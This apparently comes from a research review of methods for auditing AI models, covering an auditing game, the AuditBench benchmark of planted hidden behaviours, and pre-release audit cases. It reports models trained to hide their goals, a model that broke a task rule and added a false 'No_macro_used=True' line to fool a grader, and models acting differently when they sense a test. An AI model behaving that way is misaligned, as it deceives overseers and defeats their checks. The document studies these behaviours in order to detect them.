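Anthropic's best-known game uses a copy of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training text included documents about an invented paper, attributed to the University of Oxford, on the errors of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the copy to act on 47 of them while concealing why. An investigator wins by discovering that the model has learned that these habits exploit errors in the scoring, and finding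 the habits alone is not enough.

People and AI agents had already investigated this model, and their success depended on access to its training data. Real investigators may not have that help, because the data responsible for a behaviour may be very rare or not exist as separate documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained an NLA on general text without the invented paper. They gave it to an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that was unfamiliar with the published game. In a typical successful audit, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and used the NLA to read the activations behind the reply. The NLA described the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases".

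Without the training data, auditors won between 12 and 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. A sparse autoencoder pointed to individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but did not reveal the idea that connected them.

This is a large relative improvement from a low starting point. At 13 per cent a run, ten independent runs would find the flaw at least once about 75 per cent of the time, compared with at most about 26 per cent at the lower rate. But the developer would then have to work out which of the ten reports was right.

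The result also depended on conditions that a real audit may not meet. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a later layer included specific habits but never the idea behind them, so an auditor who reads the wrong layer could miss that idea. The NLA also started as a copy of the flawed model, so it had already learned about the invented paper. A flaw that arose by accident would probably not come with documents explaining it, and the NLA might be unable to describe it. When auditors could search the text that contained the paper, searching for "reward model" found it almost immediately, and the NLA was close to a distraction. Anthropic calls the game a toy model and interprets the results cautiously.

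### A benchmark with 56 planted flaws

Comparing tools on a single flawed model can favour one of them by luck. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. They taught each behaviour to some models through documents describing it and to others through example conversations showing it, then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

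The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. It made 16 attempts on every model with each set of tools. In each attempt it could write up to 25,000 tokens and then submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It could always talk to the target, and most sets added one tool.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Investigations that found the behaviour |
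|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries of Petri's test conversations | 30.9% |
| Writing the start of the target's reply, with many prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with many prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Having the target continue plain text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |

The most effective tools used the models' outputs alone. They may work because the models had learned to hide certain behaviour when responding as an assistant, and continuing plain text takes them out of that role. The investigator got almost no benefit from these tools when it had to write the prompts itself, and needed a helper model to produce many varied ones.

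The five tools that read or alter activations, including activation oracles, did worse than the best behavioural tools. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models that had learned from example conversations, they made almost no difference. On the hardest targets, tools that helped on other targets often made the investigator less successful.

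Activation oracles may still read something useful. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce accurate evidence and still fail to help, because the investigator used it too little, could not separate the evidence from the noise or did not turn it into a hypothesis. They call this the tool-to-agent gap, and a stronger investigator might close some of it. Human factors researchers have long seen the same gap between information on a screen and what an operator does with it. The *AuditBench* results do not include NLAs, because the paper came out in February 2026, three months before Anthropic published the NLA method.

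The way the researchers planted a flaw mattered about as much as the tool. When models had received the weaker training against confession, the investigator with the best tool found 86.6 per cent of the behaviours they had learned from documents. On models trained with example conversations, the gains were modest and mostly disappeared under the stronger training. Flaws that arise in ordinary training are probably more like those learned from example conversations, because a model usually learns a bad habit by being rewarded for it, not by reading about it. If so, developers should expect success rates closer to the lower figures. Every model in the benchmark had a flaw, so the scores do not show how often the investigator would report a flaw in a model that had none.

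The tools also differed in which behaviours they helped find. With Petri's summaries, the investigator identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without them. But it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 attempts with the summaries, compared with 60 without. Adding a tool can make an investigation less likely to find behaviours that simple conversation would have revealed, so a developer with enough resources should run several separate investigations with different tools.

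### Three cases from audits before release

Researchers who plant a flaw in a model know what an audit should find, but people auditing a new model do not know what they are looking for. Three cases from Anthropic's audits of new models show what NLAs contributed.

The clearest success concerned the early version of Opus 4.6 that answered an English message in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often the NLA's descriptions mentioned each language. Mentions of the language the model later used appeared well before the switch, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. In the Russian case, the user had mentioned vodka, but "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before that word. The model also still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka"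 with "champagne".

The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English and left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to look for faint signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers searched the training data and found examples like this. The finding is persuasive because it did not depend on the descriptions being right, since they only suggested where to look.

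In another case, an automated behavioural audit found that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools, as it did in the sum with the rigged code tool. The model's instructions presented the tool's output as hidden from the user but also told it to report results accurately, so an investigator could reasonably suspect deliberate deception. The descriptions, and an attribution graph that traced the answer, indicated that the model had preferred an answer it had already worked out. A developer would try to correct that fault differently from deception.

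The third case came from a training transcript of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to complete a task without using macros, which are shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The NLA's descriptions contained reasoning about a program that would grade the work, and presented the line as a way to mislead that program. The model wrote none of this reasoning down. Unlike in the language case, nobody has confirmed the NLA's account with an independent method, but the script does contain the false line.

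In all three cases the odd behaviour was already visible in a transcript. The descriptions helped to explain it, and in the language case they led the researchers to a cause they could remove. A developer who knows the cause can also look for the same problem elsewhere. But the descriptions did not warn of behaviour that had never occurred. The measurements of unspoken awareness are the closest NLAs have come to revealing something that transcripts don't show.

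### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses evidence from such audits in a formal argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Two of its main claims are that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting undetected, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The second claim rests partly on Anthropic's assessment of its models before release. The report lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

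In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

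This is a judgement by informed outsiders, not a measurement. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test any models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. Its feedback led to small changes in wording and method but did not alter the conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future reviews.

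Their reason for agreeing with Anthropic matters more than the agreement, because reassurance based on limited capabilities weakens each time a developer releases a more capable model. The argument would then have to rely more on audits. By November, in 43 per cent of audit transcripts from Anthropic's newest model, the company's own measure linked a choice the model made to its awareness of a test.

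## How much work each strand has received

Researchers have put far more effort into building tools that explain AI models than into testing whether those tools help people. Several counts support this, but their estimates of the gap vary widely. Nobody has counted the general-automation strand and the machine-learning strand in the same way, so any overall comparison of the two is rough.

### Explainable AI papers that involve people

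The lowest figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They spent three months with a research librarian designing a search of Scopus, a large database of research papers, and then narrowed the results in four steps:

1. They collected English-language papers whose title or abstract contained "XAI" (short for explainable AI), or a word such as "explainable" or "transparent" next to "AI" or "machine learning". Without reviews, this gave 18,254 papers.
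2. They kept the papers whose title or abstract also had "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". This left 253.
3. They read these and dropped 16 that were off topic, such as philosophical arguments about explanation. This left 237.
4. Three people checked whether each paper described a test of its explanation method with people. They found that 128 did and 109 did not.

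The 128 papers are 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that she had expected 30 or 40 per cent.

The true share is almost certainly higher than 0.7 per cent, because Suh and colleagues read only 253 papers. They treated the other 18,001 as untested because their titles and abstracts lacked the right pair of words. The word list omitted "study" and "participants", so an abstract that mentioned "a user study with 40 nurses" would have failed at the second step. Suh and colleagues accept that their search is imprecise, but point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7 per cent.

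Other searches suggest an error of roughly that size. Peters and Carman's *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found 220 papers with user studies published between January 2012 and July 2022. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues' *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (2025) analysed 607. If all 607 were among the 18,254 papers in the Scopus search, they would be 3.3 per cent of it. Rong, Leemann and colleagues' *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) is narrower and covers 97 core papers from five years.

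Surveys that examine every paper in a sample give even higher shares. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) covers 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper, and its answers put the share with a user study at 11 per cent. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and disagreed with three. That error rate is about as large as the 11 per cent, so the true share could be several points higher or lower. In an older survey of 300 papers from top AI conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, one in five reported an evaluation with users.

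Between 3 and 20 per cent of explainable AI papers probably involve a test with people. That is many times the headline figure, but still a small minority for a field that aims to make AI understandable to people.

### The quality of the user studies

Many of these tests provide little evidence of whether an explanation works. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the 607 papers did not compare explanations with a baseline or a placebo explanation, and that participants and tasks rarely resembled real users and real work.

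A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but contains no information about the decision. For the pharmacy agent, it might be "The agent placed this order after considering the stock position." Suppose (with invented numbers) that pharmacists correctly predict 62 per cent of the agent's decisions without an explanation, 74 per cent with the placebo and 78 per cent with the real explanation. Without the placebo condition, researchers would attribute the whole gain of 16 percentage points to the explanation. Its content accounts for only four of those points, and the other 12 might come from practice or from reading the order more slowly.

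Suh and colleagues found other weaknesses in the 128 papers. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some tests had only two or three experts. Many evaluations only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or whether they preferred it to an obviously worse alternative. Such answers are poor evidence that a method works, because Hase and Bansal's students gave high ratings to explanations that did not clearly improve their predictions.

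Sample sizes are another problem. Of the 220 papers that Peters and Carman reviewed, 194 gave no reason for the number of people they tested, yet 150 drew conclusions about people or users in general. Papers that justified their sample size tended to have larger samples. The usual justification is a power analysis, which estimates how many observations a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. To compare two proportions, p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

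n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The two constants allow a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a new description raises the share of wrong orders that pharmacists reject from 65 to 75 per cent. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.415 ÷ 0.01, or about 325 judgements of wrong orders in each group. If each pharmacist judges ten wrong orders, the hospital needs at least 33 pharmacists with the description and 33 without it, so two or three experts would be too few. It would probably need more than 33 in each group, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

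### The operator experiments

The best count of transparency experiments with operators comes from van de Merwe and colleagues, who found 17 qualifying studies in peer-reviewed papers from 2000 to January 2021. Each study concerned safety-critical work, compared different degrees of transparency, and measured situation awareness, workload or performance. They searched three databases with keywords for a machine ("automation", "robot"), a quality ("transparent", "explainable") and an effect ("workload", "effectiveness"). The search returned 1,714 records, including 139 duplicates. They narrowed these to 59 by title and abstract, then read those in full to select the 17.

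Nine of the 17 studies were military, mostly about controlling drones or supporting ground troops. Driving, civil aviation and civil defence had two each, and nuclear power and robotics had one each. None was about office work like the chief pharmacist's. Eight of the 17 based their displays on the same design model, SAT, so the evidence covers a narrow range of displays as well as jobs.

It is tempting to divide one count by another. Seventeen of 1,575 distinct records is 1.1 per cent, which looks close to Suh's 0.7 per cent, and 128 papers is about seven and a half times 17. Neither comparison means much, because the searches differ at every stage:

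- The keywords "machine", "transparent" and "effective" could match a paper about cutting clear plastic, so the 1,575 records are not a count of research on automation transparency. The Scopus search tied its words to AI.
- A test that asked three experts whether they liked an explanation would count towards the 128, but not towards the 17. Hase and Bansal's experiment would also fail to qualify for the 17, because classifying film reviews is not safety-critical.
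- The operator search stopped in January 2021. It therefore misses the experiments since 2023 in which people chose between two uncrewed vehicles, and those are among the largest and most consistent.

Both searches also miss much of the general-automation strand. Sarter and Woods's 1993 study of airline pilots predates the period covered by the operator search and did not compare displays. Norman drew his conclusions from accidents and incidents.

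A fair comparison would use one search, the same years and one rule, such as counting only experiments that gave people two or more kinds of description and scored their decisions. The machine-learning total would then fall a long way, since most of the 607 papers lack a baseline, and the operator total would rise because it would include the recent experiments. The two totals might be much closer than the raw counts are. The machine-learning strand would still have far more papers that propose tools, since 77 per cent of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed introduced a new method.

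### Counting people

Paper counts don't separate high-level descriptions from mechanistic work well. In the conference survey, 31 per cent of papers were about concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders, and 19 per cent were about mechanistic interpretability, but a paper could belong to both groups and activation verbalizers had no separate group. Staffing estimates are more useful. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates the number of full-time-equivalent researchers working on each research agenda. The third column below roughly classifies each agenda by the tools it involves.

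| Agenda | Full-time equivalents | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 | Mechanistic |
| Sparse autoencoders and similar tools | 50–100 | Mechanistic |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | Mixed |
| AI explanations of AIs, including Transluce's Docent | 15–30 | Mostly high-level descriptions |
| Training models to explain internals, including activation oracles | 2–20 | High-level descriptions |

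The two mechanistic agendas add up to 150–300 people and the two descriptive ones to 17–50. At the midpoints of these ranges, about seven people worked on mechanisms for every one who worked on descriptions. The ratio could be as low as 3 or as high as 18.

The ranges are wide because Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, its staff do not specialise in most of the subjects, and one person can appear under several agendas. A researcher at AE Studio, one of the organisations covered, commented that its entry listed paper titles that did not exist, apparently written by a language model. The boundary between the two kinds of work is also unclear. The agenda that includes Docent also covers automatic descriptions of individual neurons, and the review lists Petri, Anthropic's behavioural testing tool, under attacks on models, an agenda of more than 100 people.

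*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a second estimate, counted by organisation. It estimates that 620 people work in technical AI safety, 122 of them at organisations labelled "interpretability", including 40 at Anthropic, 29 at Goodfire and 15 at Transluce. The label is crude because it covers all the Anthropic safety staff counted, including those in its large behavioural testing teams, and because Transluce studies behaviour as much as internals. Readers objected that the post leaves out safety researchers at universities and other organisations without a safety label, which may explain why its total for all interpretability is lower than the middle of Arb Research's range for reverse engineering alone.

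The post has no category for human factors, so a psychologist who tests cockpit displays at a university or a defence laboratory would not appear in it. It therefore cannot be used to count the people working in the general-automation strand.

Both estimates date from 2025 and already look outdated. Anthropic published its natural language autoencoders in 2026, and its interpretability team has since moved towards translating activations into text, so the share of people working on descriptions has probably risen. Spending is even harder to compare because Arb Research names the funders of many agendas but did not compile the amounts.

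### Foundations before more methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, argue that explainability researchers have worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before agreeing on what an explanation should achieve or how to tell whether it does. Only 11 per cent of the conference papers formally defined a goal for explanation. Fifty-six per cent claimed to test faithfulness, but the various tests of faithfulness measure different things, and a method can pass some and fail others.

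The team also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and only four had run a user study. Eighteen had picked a method because it was easy to set up, 16 because it was popular, and 10 because rigorous research supported it. Twenty-six said the methods had helped at least moderately, but people who like explanations may have been more willing to answer the survey, and people can be enthusiastic about a tool they misunderstand.

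Srinivas (2026), one of the survey team, describes how the survey came about in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*. In 2023 he helped organise a workshop on practical uses of explainable AI, but few papers on such uses were submitted, even though the organisers had asked for them. The best, in his view, helped to improve the manufacture of solar cells. The organisers wondered whether companies were using explanations successfully without publishing the results, and the survey was partly an attempt to find out.

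The paper asks researchers to define the problem, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness, name a real use, and try the method with its intended users. By this standard, activation verbalizers have a mixed record. The explanation of why Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian was refutable, because a search of the training data could have found nothing to support it. But nobody has tested whether an overseer like the pharmacist makes better decisions with a verbalizer's output.

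Moshkovitz and colleagues also propose a way to run fewer user studies. Researchers would first check, on a specific task, whether an automatic score predicts how well people perform with the explanation. If it does, they could use the score to develop the tool, then test it with people again at the end. This would suit natural language autoencoders, because Bazzani and Mossing found that the reconstruction score can keep rising while the descriptions become less useful for some questions.

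The paper considers the objection that useful definitions may emerge from trying things out, as they did in deep learning, where working systems came before theory. It replies that deep learning had clear measures of success, such as accuracy on shared benchmarks, while explainability has none. This reply is convincing for tools meant to help ordinary users but less so for tools meant to find hidden behaviour, because *AuditBench*, with its 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, provides such a measure, though an imperfect one. The paper does not call for a pause in new methods, and it exempts research on model internals whose main purpose is scientific understanding.

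### Where the next researcher would add most

Early work on a problem usually finds the easier results, so one more person should add less to a crowded field than to a small one. Suppose a field's progress grows with the logarithm of the number of people in it, so that each doubling adds the same amount. The next person to join n others then adds about V ÷ n, where V reflects the problem's importance and tractability. About 225 people work on mechanisms and 33 on descriptions, so if V is the same for both, a newcomer would add roughly seven times as much to the work on descriptions.

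For the same reason, the case for experiments with overseers is even stronger. In the conference survey, about 475 papers proposed a method and about 68 included a user study. None of the operator experiments discussed earlier tested how people supervise a learned system. A newcomer who ran one good experiment of that kind would have almost no competition.

But the logarithm is an assumption, and nobody has measured V. A group may also be small because the problem is hard. For example, little has helped people catch bad advice in operator experiments, so someone who joins to make overseers better at catching rare errors may find progress slow.

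Measuring whether overseers catch errors is much easier. The study of 66 or more pharmacists would be a modest expense for a company that sells ordering agents to 200 hospitals. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because such studies are slower and more expensive than computer experiments. They want reviewers to give more credit for evaluation. If cost and lack of credit explain the shortage of user studies, that is a good reason to enter the field, because the experiments are feasible.

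Engineers may need to do more than read human factors research, despite the objection that it already covers most of what matters. In 2017 Tim Miller and two colleagues published a well-known complaint that explainable AI researchers ignored the social sciences and rarely tested their work with people. Only 11 of the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues selected cited it, and five of those 11 still reported no test with people. The older research also contains little about descriptions that may be false, which is the main difficulty with verbalizers.

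AI agents also complicate the comparison, because they now do part of the engineering. Agents ran the experiments on individual neurons for Tigges and colleagues, and a language model read the 617 conference papers for Moshkovitz's team. Counts of people therefore understate the effort spent on tools, and one more engineer adds less than you would expect from the headcounts. This strengthens the case for experiments with people, because agents can help design and analyse them but cannot yet replace the participants. Hong and Roth, for instance, found that a language model's predictions often differed from people's.

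But agents may also become the main readers of descriptions. Language models already do the investigating in *AuditBench* and read the transcripts in Docent. If the pharmacist only sees a short report from an AI investigator, testing how well she reads raw verbalizer output would not help her hospital much. It would be more useful to give her reports that are sometimes wrong and measure how often she notices the errors.
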